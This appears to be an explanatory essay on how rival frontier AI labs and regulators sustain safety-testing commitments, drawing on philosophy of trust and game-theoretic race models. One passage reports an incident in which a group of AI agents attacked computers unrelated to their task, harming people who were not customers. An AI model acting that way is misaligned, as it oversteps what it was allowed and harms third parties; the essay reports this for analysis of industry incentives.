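# Trust and cooperation without personal ties: how competing AI labs and their regulators keep shared safety commitments

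## What does it mean to trust a rival or a regulator one barely knows?

To trust another party is to rely on it to do what it has promised, when you stand to lose if it does not. Philosophers have mostly studied trust between individuals, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* uses trust between two people as the model for other kinds. Competing companies and the officials who oversee them are a harder case, because they often know little about one another and may be on bad terms, yet each depends on what the others do. This is now a practical problem for frontier labs, the companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability currently available, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These labs make safety commitments, which are promises to do or not do something in order to reduce the risks of their models.

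Suppose two labs compete for the same customers, and each promises not to release a new model until outsiders have tested it for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks. Testing takes weeks. A lab that cuts it short reaches the market first, and a rival that waited may lose contracts for good. Neither lab can observe the other's work, so if one goes quiet for a month, the other cannot tell whether outsiders are testing the model or engineers are preparing to launch it without them.

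Regulators, public bodies with legal powers over the industry, need labs to report truthfully on systems that the regulators could not build themselves. The labs want regulators to bind every competitor to the same rules and to protect trade secrets. Government testing institutes, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, examine models for dangerous abilities. They need access before release and enough time to test, while the labs that admit them need to know that they are competent and will not leak. Independent evaluators, such as the American non-profit METR, do similar work outside government. They have to be free to report a bad result, even though the lab can refuse them access the next time. Each lab also needs to know that its rivals must meet the same standard to pass.

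### Trust and mere reliance

Much of the modern debate about trust starts from the philosopher Annette Baier's article *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Baier points out that people can go on relying on others they have stopped trusting. Shoppers may have no choice but to use the local store after a poisoner has tampered with its food, and they then rely on the next poisoner's fear of the new security guards. For Baier, trust is reliance on another's good will, while mere reliance can rest on habit, fear or any other dependable motive. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, might have been disappointed had he slept in one day, but he would not have let them down, whereas someone who trusts can be betrayed. Baier therefore first defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or lack of good will.

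Most real cases combine reliance on someone's self-interest with trust in their goodwill. Baier's shopper relies on the shopkeeper's concern for profit to keep poisoners out, but also trusts him to want his customers unharmed, at least as long as that doesn't hurt his profits. A safety commitment in a competitive market is a promise about what a lab will do when safety does conflict with profit. When there is no conflict, a lab that cares about safety and one that cares only about revenue may behave alike, so a clean record from those times is weak evidence of which kind of lab it is.

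Trust does not require closeness. Baier notes that soldiers under a white flag trust declared enemies not to fire, and that British burglars and police used to trust each other not to carry deadly weapons. She analyses trust as a relation with three places, in which A trusts B with some valued thing C. A lab can therefore trust a competitor to test its models and still expect the worst of its recruiting. The trusted party must also respect these limits. Baier's babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kindly he meant it. So would a testing institute that a lab had let in to look for biological risks, if it passed the lab's product plans to another ministry. Trust between two parties can also be bad for others. Baier remarks that exploitation and conspiracy thrive on it too, and two labs that trusted each other completely could use that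 trust to hide accidents.

Critics of Baier answer that goodwill is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. They say it is unnecessary because people trust strangers without presuming anything about their feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several reasons why it may also be insufficient. A confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. People may also wish others well without wanting to be counted on. A lab, for example, could care sincerely about public safety and still refuse to let anyone hold it to a test date. Karen Jones, who at first defended a version of Baier's account, met this last objection by adding the condition that the trusted person must be moved favourably by the thought that someone is counting on her. Jones later gave up the goodwill theory because she had come to reject the narrow reading of goodwill as friendly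 feeling, and feared that the broad reading, which includes conscientiousness and the like, made the word a catch-all for any positive motive.

For rival companies, it is useful to define goodwill in a middle sense, as concern for another's interests for their own sake, with or without affection. A lab that tests only because it fears a fine does not have goodwill in this sense. The concern need not be for the rival, however. On an account like Baier's, the trusted party may care about the truster or about whatever the truster has entrusted to it, and two research directors who detest each other may both care about the people a faulty model would harm.

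On Katherine Hawley's account, to trust people to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and that they will do it, whatever their motive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives her example of an office worker who regularly brings too much lunch. A colleague may come to rely on the leftovers, but has no ground for feeling betrayed on the day there are none, since nobody promised any. Similarly, rivals may rely on a lab to release slowly because it has always been short of computing power, but they have no ground for complaint when it speeds up. Once the lab publishes a commitment to test before release, rivals can trust or distrust it to do so. To distrust it, in Hawley's sense, is to believe that it has this commitment but not rely on it to keep it. The commitment need not be made to the party that trusts. Hawley counts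 it as trust when a parent relies on a promise that a friend made to the daughter, to take her home from a party. A lab can likewise trust a competitor to keep a promise it made to a government.

Hawley's account faces counterexamples. Jason D'Cruz describes a financier who arranges to profit if borrowers default. He believes they have a commitment to repay but does not rely on them to do it, so on Hawley's account he distrusts them. That seems wrong, because he is only placing a bet. Andrew Kirton describes an enlisted sailor in the water who trusted his rescuers to ignore their duty to save the officers first, because the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats. The rescuers kept to their duty, and he felt betrayed. People might feel much the same about a regulator that followed its procedure to the letter while a danger grew. Others have amended the theory. *Towards a Non-Reliance Commitment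 Account of Trust* (2024) keeps the commitments but treats trust as a belief about what would happen if one relied on someone, rather than as a form of reliance.

The commitment account is still more usable for parties who barely know each other, because outsiders can read a party's commitments but not its motives. It settles when a lab has the right to feel betrayed. It helps much less in judging whether a rival will keep its word, especially when the commitment is implicit or unwelcome, and motives are again relevant evidence there. Margaret Urban Walker, another philosopher whom the encyclopedia discusses, accepts that trustworthy people may act from goodwill, pride in their role, fear of penalties or an impersonal sense of obligation. An inspector whom a lab has never met may have all of these motives except goodwill.

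### Goodwill without closeness

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes goodwill from friendship because people can feel goodwill toward strangers, and without those strangers knowing. Goodwill can arise suddenly, as when spectators take a liking to a contestant, but these spectators would not go to any trouble to help the contestant win. Holding back a finished model is a great deal of trouble for a lab, and this kind of goodwill would not be enough to make a lab do it.

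Aristotle's word for friendship, *philia*, is much broader than the English one. Eichler (2006), in *Die Freundschaft der Politik*, lists among its cases business partners, fellow travellers, comrades in war, the citizens of a city, and rulers and ruled. Many of these are friendships of utility, in which each side values the other for what it gains. Aristotle warns that such friends part when the advantage ends, because they loved the profit and not each other. Two labs may have a tie of this kind, since an accident at either would bring public anger down on both, and so each gains from the other's caution. The tie lasts only as long as each fears that anger more than it wants the lead. Aristotle adds that quarrels arise mostly in friendships of utility, and are worst when one side gives as if to a friend and then expects a return. Fixed terms leave less room for dispute about what each side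 owes, which is a reason to write a testing promise down with dates and named testers.

A further possibility is civic friendship, which Aristotle calls concord. Citizens have it when they agree about their common interest, choose the same course and carry out what they resolved together. Aristotle says a shared opinion is not enough, because people who have never met can have one. By this standard, signing the same statement about the dangers of AI would not give two lab leaders concord, but they would have it if both then waited for the testers. Aristotle does not offer a theory of trust, however. Baier found only an implicit recognition of trust's importance in his discussion of friendship, and thought that even this would cover only trust between friends.

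The political theorist Hannah Arendt took the civic idea further from personal feeling. In *On forgiveness*, a passage from *The Human Condition* (1958), she likens respect to Aristotle's political friendship because it can exist "without intimacy and without closeness". People who respect each other in this sense keep their distance, with a shared world between them, and need not admire each other's qualities or achievements. In lines quoted in the Hannah Arendt Center's *Remembrance and Gratitude* (2012), she complains that modern readers see friendship only as intimacy and so find its political relevance hard to understand. According to *Amor Mundi*, a study of her thought, one way people preserve this distance is by granting each other legal personality, which the study likens to a mask. Executives who dislike each other wear something like that mask when they meet as parties to a contract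 or as witnesses before the same official.

Arendt wanted respect for the sake of forgiveness. She argues that most wrongs are trespasses that people commit without knowing what they do, and that life can go on only if others release them from the consequences. Vengeance keeps everyone bound to the first misdeed, in a chain of reactions that need never end. Suppose a lab releases a model because it honestly but wrongly believes its testers have finished. A rival that takes this for treachery and drops its own testing has started such a chain. Arendt does not extend forgiveness to willed evil, and she treats punishment as an alternative that can also bring the matter to a close. An outsider therefore has to know which sort of wrong it has seen, which is difficult for the labs in the example because they cannot see inside each other.

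### Cooperation that needs no goodwill

Several social scientists have tried to explain cooperation without any appeal to kindness. Russell Hardin's account is the nearest to ordinary trust. In a passage from his *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), which the records-research project InterPARES Trust reproduces, one person trusts another on the ground that the other values the continuation of their relationship and so has an interest of his own in taking the first person's interests into account. Hardin calls this encapsulated interest. It fits a lab and its regulator rather well, since they will go on dealing with each other whether they like it or not. It fits two competing labs less well. Each might prefer the other to leave the market, and a lab that expects an unassailable lead has little reason to value the relationship at all. (The theory of repeated games makes this point exact.)

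Scholars disagree about whether encapsulated interest counts as trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff reasonably well because he wants to keep them near for his daydreams. He values the relationship and considers enough of their interests to maintain it, so he is trustworthy on Hardin's account, but the women would deny that he is. Lawrence Becker objects more generally that this calculating sort of trust amounts to knowledge of other people and power over them, according to Farrell in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, though Farrell thinks Becker simplifies too much. The dispute is less pressing for the public than for philosophers, because a model that a lab tests out of self-interest has still been tested. It becomes pressing when the lab's interest changes, because good conduct that depends on self-interest,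 like the employer's, lasts only as long as that interest does.

Toshio and Midori Yamagishi call this kind of confidence "assurance". Their *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan* (1994) defines it as the perception that a partner's incentives will lead it to cooperate, and reserves "trust" for a bias in how people judge a partner about whom they have incomplete information. A lab has assurance that its rival will test if the fine for skipping tests exceeds anything that an early launch could earn, whatever the lab thinks of the rival's character. The Yamagishis argued that people often get assurance by staying with the same partners, that this becomes a liability as the opportunities they forgo elsewhere grow, and that a trusting disposition helps people to leave these closed relationships. They surveyed 1,136 Japanese and 501 American respondents, on the assumption that networks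 of committed relations matter more in Japan. The results bore out most of their predictions. Americans reported more trust in people in general and considered reputation more important, while Japanese respondents saw more use in dealing through personal relations. The survey covered only attitudes, and respondents did not have to risk anything on a stranger. The distinction between trust and assurance is useful even without the national comparison. A few labs whose leaders watch each other closely may have assurance among themselves but no way of dealing with a newcomer.

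The sociologist Lynne Zucker studied what people rely on when they deal with too many strangers to trust only those they know or resemble. Her *Production of Trust* (1986), a study of the American economy from 1840 to 1920, distinguishes trust based on past exchanges, trust based on shared background, and trust based on institutions such as professional licences. Institutional trust is confidence in another party that comes from rules, auditors, courts or professional standards rather than from knowing that party. Möllering (2005), in *Understanding Trust from the Perspective of Sociological Neoinstitutionalism*, quotes Zucker's definition of trust as "a set of expectations shared by all those involved in an exchange". These expectations include broad social rules and legitimate processes. Airline passengers can board without thinking about the pilot's character because they and the airline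 expect the same things of a licensed pilot. The shared expectations in AI testing are weaker. If two labs mean different things by "tested", they lack a common rule on which to base trust, even if both are honest.

Institutions also shift the problem of trust to themselves because, as Möllering points out, they can be a source of trust between two parties only if both trust them. A lab that relies on an evaluator to check a rival's honesty must now worry about the evaluator's competence and independence. Shapiro (1987), in *The Social Control Of Impersonal Trust*, builds on the point that the sources of trust can also supply the opportunity and means to abuse it. For example, if a certificate reassures everyone, a company that has not earned it can benefit greatly from obtaining it anyway.

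In *Cooperation Without Trust?* (2005), Cook, Hardin and Levi argue that very little trust is necessary once institutions work. Elinor Ostrom summed up their argument as the claim that reliable institutions, not trust between persons, are the foundations of complex societies. Cook and colleagues still see trust as a complement to governing institutions, though not a substitute for them. The *Introduction* to a later volume from the same research project adds that in many strategic situations a healthy distrust serves people better. The two labs seem to be in such a situation. The drawback is that, past some threshold, a party that closely monitors and constrains another has stopped trusting it. Between competitors, that loss seems worth accepting, provided that the monitoring works. Where monitoring does not reach, something else has to ensure that the parties keep their promises.

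### Can a company bear goodwill?

The discussion of motives above assumed a person who has them. For Arendt, respect is for a person, and we forgive a deed for the sake of whoever did it. A frontier lab is a legal entity with a board, investors and a staff that changes every year. Hawley doubted that anyone can trust a group. Bennett (2023) explains in *Trusting groups* that her main reason was that the distinction between trust and reliance does not carry over from persons to groups. On this view, customers can rely on a company and find it unreliable, but they cannot properly say that it betrayed them. *Trusting groups* concedes that Hawley has shifted the burden of proof to those who disagree, and tries to meet it with a theory close to her own. On that theory, trust is reliance that rests on a favourable view of how the trusted party reasons about what to do, and especially of its commitments,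 which a company can also have.

Goodwill is harder to find in a lab. A lab's charter may direct the board to weigh outsiders' interests, and a lab that follows such a charter will act much as a benevolent person would. But an outsider who relies on this is relying on a rule and on whoever has the power to change it. The concern itself belongs to people, such as a chief executive, a safety team, or an engineer who would resign over a skipped test. Their concern can be real and still not determine what the company does, if they leave or the board overrules them. It is therefore safer to attribute commitments to the lab and goodwill to its staff. A rival or regulator deciding how far to rely on that goodwill should find out who in the lab can stop a release.

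The table compares goodwill, reciprocity and institutions. Reciprocity means answering cooperation with cooperation, and defection with a penalty or withdrawal. Assurance has no row of its own because the incentives behind it can come from either reciprocity or an institution.

| Source of cooperation | What it relies on | What one needs to know about the other party | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|
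| Goodwill | Concern for others' interests for their own sake | Its people's motives, and whether those people can decide | The cost outgrows the concern, or the people who care leave or lose the argument |
| Reciprocity | Each side's interest in how the other will respond | Whether it kept its word last time, and whether it still needs the relationship | A breach stays hidden, an honest mistake looks like a breach, or one side expects to win outright |
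| Institutions | Rules, auditors, courts and professional standards | Little about the party itself, but a good deal about whoever checks it | The checker lacks access, skill or independence, and its approval gives cover to abuse |

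## Why do labs that fear the same dangers still race each other?

Two labs can agree completely about the dangers of AI and still both cut their testing short. Social scientists call this a collective action problem, in which all the parties would be better off if everyone cooperated, but each expects to gain by not cooperating. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, has two similar standard versions of the problem, and trust solves only one of them.

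### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Suppose two labs have each promised to wait for outside testers before releasing a model. Whichever releases first earns 10, and the other earns 2. If both test or both skip the tests, each has an even chance of being first. A lab that tests while its rival skips has only a one-in-four chance. Skipping also makes a serious accident more likely, and the public would blame the whole industry for one, so both labs lose 1 on average if either skips. The table gives the average payoffs, with Lab 1's first.

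| | Lab 2 tests | Lab 2 skips |
|---|---|---|
| Lab 1 tests | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Lab 1 skips | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If Lab 2 tests, Lab 1 gets 7 by skipping the test and 6 by testing. If Lab 2 skips, Lab 1 gets 5 by skipping and 3 by testing. Lab 1 does better by skipping whatever Lab 2 does, and the same is true for Lab 2, so both skip and get 5 each, when they could have had 6 each if both had tested.

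Now suppose that accidents are worse, and both labs lose 3 on average if either skips.

| | Lab 2 tests | Lab 2 skips |
|---|---|---|
| Lab 1 tests | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| Lab 1 skips | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

The game has become a stag hunt, or assurance game. The name "stag hunt" comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Each lab now does best to test if its rival tests, though it still does best to skip testing if its rival skips. Both labs testing and both labs skipping are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither lab gains by changing its choice alone.

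Let *p* be the probability Lab 1 assigns to Lab 2 testing. In the stag hunt, Lab 1's expected payoff is 1 + 5*p* from testing and 3 + 2*p* from skipping, so it should test once *p* is above two thirds. Good evidence that Lab 2 keeps its promises can therefore be enough to persuade Lab 1 to test. In the prisoner's dilemma, Lab 1's expected payoff is 3 + 3*p* from testing and 5 + 2*p* from skipping, so skipping is better even when *p* is 1. Evidence that Lab 2 is honest then only shows Lab 1 that it can cheat safely. Lab 1 has no reason to test unless something, such as a fine, changes the payoffs.

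The tables apply a formula from *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND that models two countries. In the formula, *A* is the payoff for coming first, *B* is the payoff for coming second, *x* is the chance that a cautious player beats a hasty one, and *c* is the cost that haste imposes on both. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, and a coordination game like the stag hunt if it is smaller. In the example the left side is 0.25 × 8, or 2, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the accident cost is 1 and a stag hunt when it is 3. The report assumes that both players see the same risks. If Lab 1 thinks the cost is 3 and Lab 2 thinks it is 1, Lab 2 will skip no matter what Lab 1 does, and Lab 1, if it knows this, does best to skip too.

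### Which game are the labs in?

Those who think a race is unavoidable usually describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects this description, which it identifies as central to the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do. The paper argues that racing increases the racer's own risks, may bring smaller benefits than its supporters expect, and makes rivals more likely to race.

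*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 online essay by a philosophy teacher, tries to locate the boundary between the two games. If neither side builds a superhuman AI, nothing happens. If one side builds it alone, that side either wins or loses control of the AI, and losing control is a disaster for everyone. When its rival will hold back, a side should hold back too if the chance of losing control is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the size of the disaster. If the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the boundary is 10 per cent. If they are equal, it is 50 per cent. The harm of losing the race does not affect the boundary, because a side cannot lose to a rival that is holding back. According to the essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of 10 per cent or more. One reader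 objected that individual decision-makers may put a very high value on winning, since a superhuman AI might save them from dying of old age.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models an AGI race in which the severity of a catastrophe has no effect on the decision to race, because waiting does not make the catastrophe less likely and whoever reaches AGI first dominates completely. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, waiting keeps the peace, so the worse a war would be, the more a country must stand to gain before it strikes first.

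The two positions differ mainly in what they assume about the rival. In both tables, if Lab 2 skips testing, Lab 1 gains exactly 2 by skipping too, because it bears the accident cost either way. That gain would be the same even if the accident cost were 100. If Lab 2 tests, Lab 1 can avoid the whole accident cost by testing too. Fear of a shared disaster therefore restrains a lab only to the extent that it believes others might hold back. This is harder to believe with several rivals. Suppose a lab has four, and one skipping is enough to restart the race. Even if the lab is 90 per cent sure that each will test, and their choices are independent, the chance that all four test is only about 66 per cent, just short of the two thirds that the stag hunt requires.

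### How enmity lowers safety

In the tables a lab either tests or does not, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each team choose how careful to be. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is called enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

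In the first case, teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. They all choose the same safety level *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, so the team's expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. It also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster if it wins, so its expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The teams settle where gain and loss are equal, at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or at total safety if that figure is 1 or more.

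Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. When *µ* = 1, the largest possible lead in capability helps a team as much as dropping every precaution. Their formulas then give the following probabilities of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
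|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Nobody knows the right value of *µ*, so these figures are not forecasts. If capability mattered five times as much, the 80 per cent in the top row would fall to zero. Whether the risk rises or falls as conditions change is more informative than the exact percentages. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With *µ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent for two teams and about 1.3 per cent for five.

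Information about capabilities raises the risk because a leader that can see a close rival has a reason to hurry. When every lab knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, the level of enmity between labs. A lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.2 at full enmity and 0.4 at half. However, a later paper, *Information Hazards in AI Races*, finds that public knowledge of capabilities makes everyone better off when capability is less decisive for the outcome. Neither finding counts against openness about safety work, because both concern information about who is ahead. A lab can show that it tests its models without revealing how capable its next one is.

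Lower enmity reduces the risk in every row of the table. Enmity here measures a lack of goodwill, in the previous section's sense, since a team that cared about its rival's interests for their own sake would not count the rival's safe success as a total loss. Goodwill would also help in the prisoner's dilemma above. If each lab valued a unit of the other's payoff at more than a third of a unit of its own, testing would become a lab's best response to a rival that tests, and the game would turn into a stag hunt. Goodwill can have this effect because it changes what a lab wants, which merely expecting the rival to be honest does not.

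In the model, however, the enmity term *e* also includes commercial loss. A lab that admired its competitor would still mind losing the market to it, though a contract to share the winnings might make even hostile labs mind much less. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* studies such a contract and finds that firms can often agree on one, as long as no clear leader has emerged. In theory, the contract can guarantee full safety and raise every firm's expected payoff. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity through trust-building, joint projects and common aims.

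### What would make cooperation easier

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) starts from a general payoff table for two companies and identifies five factors that make cooperation more likely. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote it while working at OpenAI.

The first factor, high trust, is a company's confidence that others will cooperate, which is *p* in the example above. A lab could gain this confidence from independent evaluators who had seen how a rival tests its models. Shared upside is the value of everyone cooperating. It would be larger for the labs if, say, hospitals and banks would buy much more from an industry in which every company tested properly.

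Low exposure means a company loses little if it cooperates and others do not. A lab that delays one release by two weeks is less exposed than a lab that stops training for a year, and long contracts with customers would protect either. Low advantage means a company gains little by cheating while others cooperate, for example because a regulator would block the release. Shared downside means all the companies lose heavily if nobody cooperates. Whether a lab has this reason to cooperate depends on whether it expects a major accident to bring emergency bans on the whole industry.

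In the stag hunt above, Lab 1 had to be two-thirds sure of Lab 2 before testing made sense. Changing any one of the four payoffs by one unit in the helpful direction lowers that threshold to one half. A lab can therefore make itself easier to cooperate with even if its rivals' opinion of it does not improve. Askell and colleagues add that trust and incentives affect each other. When one company is visibly distrustful, the next has a reason to be distrustful too, and a close race makes cheating more tempting, which lowers everyone's confidence. A less cautious company that underrates the risks has the same effect on its more cautious rivals.

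Askell and colleagues mostly assume that companies care only about profit. They do not believe this, and they warn that describing companies this way can help make it true. They assume it because other motives, such as employees' concern about harm, will usually favour caution, so their analysis describes a kind of worst case.

### More firms and a bigger prize

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models the race as a contest between firms with limited resources. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first but leaves less for safety. Spending on safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI's arrival. In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

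In the model, firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, they race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Dziuda explained to UChicago News, in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the harm from a disaster drops out of the decision for the same reason. This reasoning could explain why executives warn of catastrophe and continue to invest billions, and why they might sincerely want regulation that binds everyone. It does not show that any particular executive is sincere, since a firm that wanted rules to keep out newcomers could say the same things.

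More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical size. With few competitors, extra resources may improve safety because firms have more to spend on it, so restricting computing power could backfire. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, commitment devices and a cautious public project can each help in some conditions. Commitment devices matter most for the labs' promises, because if one firm can convincingly bind itself to go slower, its rivals should slow down too. In the prisoner's dilemma table, such a promise would achieve nothing, because Lab 2 skips either way. In the working paper's model, firms can adjust how much they spend on speed, and a firm presumably has less reason to hurry when its rival has credibly slowed down.

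Whether extra firms make a race more dangerous depends on how one models it. *Competitively irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same economists, found that the danger comes from having at least two players, and that adding more reduces recklessness. In that model, all players end up equally active, and only the most reckless one determines whether a level of activity can last. Since the two models give conflicting results about the number of players, they are a weak basis for merging labs. It would be safer to find out which lab is most reckless and what it wants.

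### When a pause serves self-interest

The models above mostly concern how fast to go. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when two states would benefit from stopping. The preprint has not been peer reviewed. It comes from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. In the model, each state either pauses, with full safety, or races, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins. The 15 per cent is the paper's own estimate, based on surveys of AI researchers.

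Four quantities determine the result. The capability gap is how far the front-runner leads the laggard. The winner's advantage *W* runs from 0, where second place is as good as first, to 1, where the winner takes everything. *C* is the cost of losing control, measured against a safe win, which counts as 1. The last, *σ*, is uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. A state does best to pause alongside a pausing rival if

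*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) × (1 − *e*^(−0.15/*σ*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1,

where *P* is its chance of winning when both make the same choice and *e* is the mathematical constant, not enmity. A second threshold gives the cost at which it would pause even while its rival raced. Together these divide the possibilities into four "worlds":

- In Safe Harmony, both states pause.
- In Preemption, both race, because each fears the other's advantage more than the catastrophe. The prisoner's dilemma belongs here.
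- In Trust, both prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each fears that it will pause alone. This is the stag hunt.
- In Subversion, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

The preprint's formulas put two equal states with *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1 in Preemption if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, they are in Trust, and above that in Safe Harmony. Lowering *W* to 0.7, or doubling *σ*, cuts the first threshold from 1.6 to about 0.8. A pause is therefore easier when the loser can share the prize, or when there is more doubt that the prize exists.

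Subversion requires one side to have a clear lead. If the front-runner would win 95 per cent of the time when both make the same choice, it pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard can then raise its chance of winning from 5 to 19 per cent by racing, and it keeps racing until the cost of losing control is about 3.9 times the value of winning. In a September 2026 column for The New Indian Express, Aditya Sinha treats a recent essay by Amodei as a case of Subversion, because it asks American labs to slow down while export controls hold China back. He points out that Subversion ends when the laggard comes to fear catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. This is true in the model, where a wider gap makes the laggard less willing to pause. But a wider gap also makes a reckless laggard less likely to win, so export controls could reduce the danger without ending the race.

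Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls, government summits and new safety institutes. This evidence shows that more people are worried, but not that any government values the loss at 1.6 times the prize, and they accept that competition still dominates. The players they describe are also states rather than labs. A leading position in a market is presumably worth less than global supremacy, while the catastrophe is the same, so labs would have more reason to pause. But there are more than two labs, and Roussel and colleagues expect extra players to leave less room for a pause.

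### Does competition reward safety instead?

Roussel and colleagues, like Armstrong and colleagues, treat the race as a single decision. But labs release models year after year, which gives them chances to punish cheating, and *To regulate or not* (2019) includes teams that play safe for as long as everyone else does. Repetition may not make everyone play safe, though. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), anonymous pairs played rival companies for ten rounds on average, choosing safe or unsafe development each time, and falling behind led to unsafe choices. Strangers in a laboratory game are very different from a company with a board and lawyers, but the result fits the laggard in Subversion.

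Being first may also be worth less than in the models. Askell and colleagues note that latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that the race may be a continuing effort to stay ahead, with no finish line. Abraham and colleagues add that small accidents could turn the public against a hasty developer, which could then lose its lead. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can lead firms to release too early or too late. They rush when being first is an advantage, especially if their technologies are similar, but they may also wait too long in order to learn from a rival's experiments.

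Some people in the industry go further and argue that the market already punishes unsafe AI. According to Sinha, the investor David Sacks holds that legal liability puts a price on misaligned systems, which pursue aims their makers did not intend, and two chief executives have said that customers abandon such systems. If they are right, the payoff tables are wrong, because an accident would hurt the careless lab more than its rivals. Suppose that a lab that skips testing in the prisoner's dilemma above also loses customers and pays damages. If this added loss is more than 1, the game becomes a stag hunt. If it is more than 2, testing is the best choice whatever the rival does, so neither lab needs to trust the other.

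Drug companies also profit from speed, but Askell and colleagues argue that regulation, liability and market forces keep them from racing to the bottom on safety by making them pay for more of the harm they cause. They think these pressures are weaker in AI. Buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, and sometimes its developer cannot either. A company also cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets, so the threat of a lawsuit does least to prevent the worst accidents.

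Much of the harm may also fall on people who never bought the product. Sinha gives an example from the summer of 2026, when a group of OpenAI's agents, programs that act on their own over many steps, attacked computers that had nothing to do with their task. The victims were not OpenAI's customers, so they could not respond by switching to a competitor. They could sue, but only after the damage was done.

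## When does reciprocity hold rivals to a safety commitment?

Labs that release one model after another can respond to a rival's broken promise at their next release. A lab that skips the agreed tests gains an advantage once, but may then lose its rivals' cooperation for as long as they compete. Whether this risk deters the lab depends on how much it values the future, how soon its rivals find out and how they respond.

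### The price of a broken promise

Suppose two labs play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with one round per release. Each earns *R* if both test and *P* if both skip the tests. A lab that skips while its rival tests earns *T*, the temptation payoff. Let *d* be the weight a lab gives the next round relative to the current one, which combines its patience with the chance that there will be a next round. For example, if a lab values the next round's money at 95 per cent of this round's and sees a 10 per cent chance that the rivalry ends first, its *d* is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855.

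Now let each lab test until the other skips, and then skip forever. Game theorists call this strategy the grim trigger. A lab that keeps testing earns *R* in every round, which is worth *R*/(1 − *d*) in total. A lab that skips now earns *T* once and *P* in every later round, which is worth *T* + *dP*/(1 − *d*). Testing is at least as good if

*d* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. The prisoner's dilemma in the previous section, with payoffs of 7, 6 and 5, has the same threshold. Two labs that would skip the tests in a single round can therefore keep testing out of self-interest if each gives the next round at least half the weight of the current one.

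Rival labs may still fail to keep a commitment to safety testing, even when they face the same choice repeatedly. If each lab expects the other to skip testing in every round, neither gains by testing alone. Repetition therefore makes the prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best to cooperate only if it expects the other to.

### Secret training runs and unpublished tests

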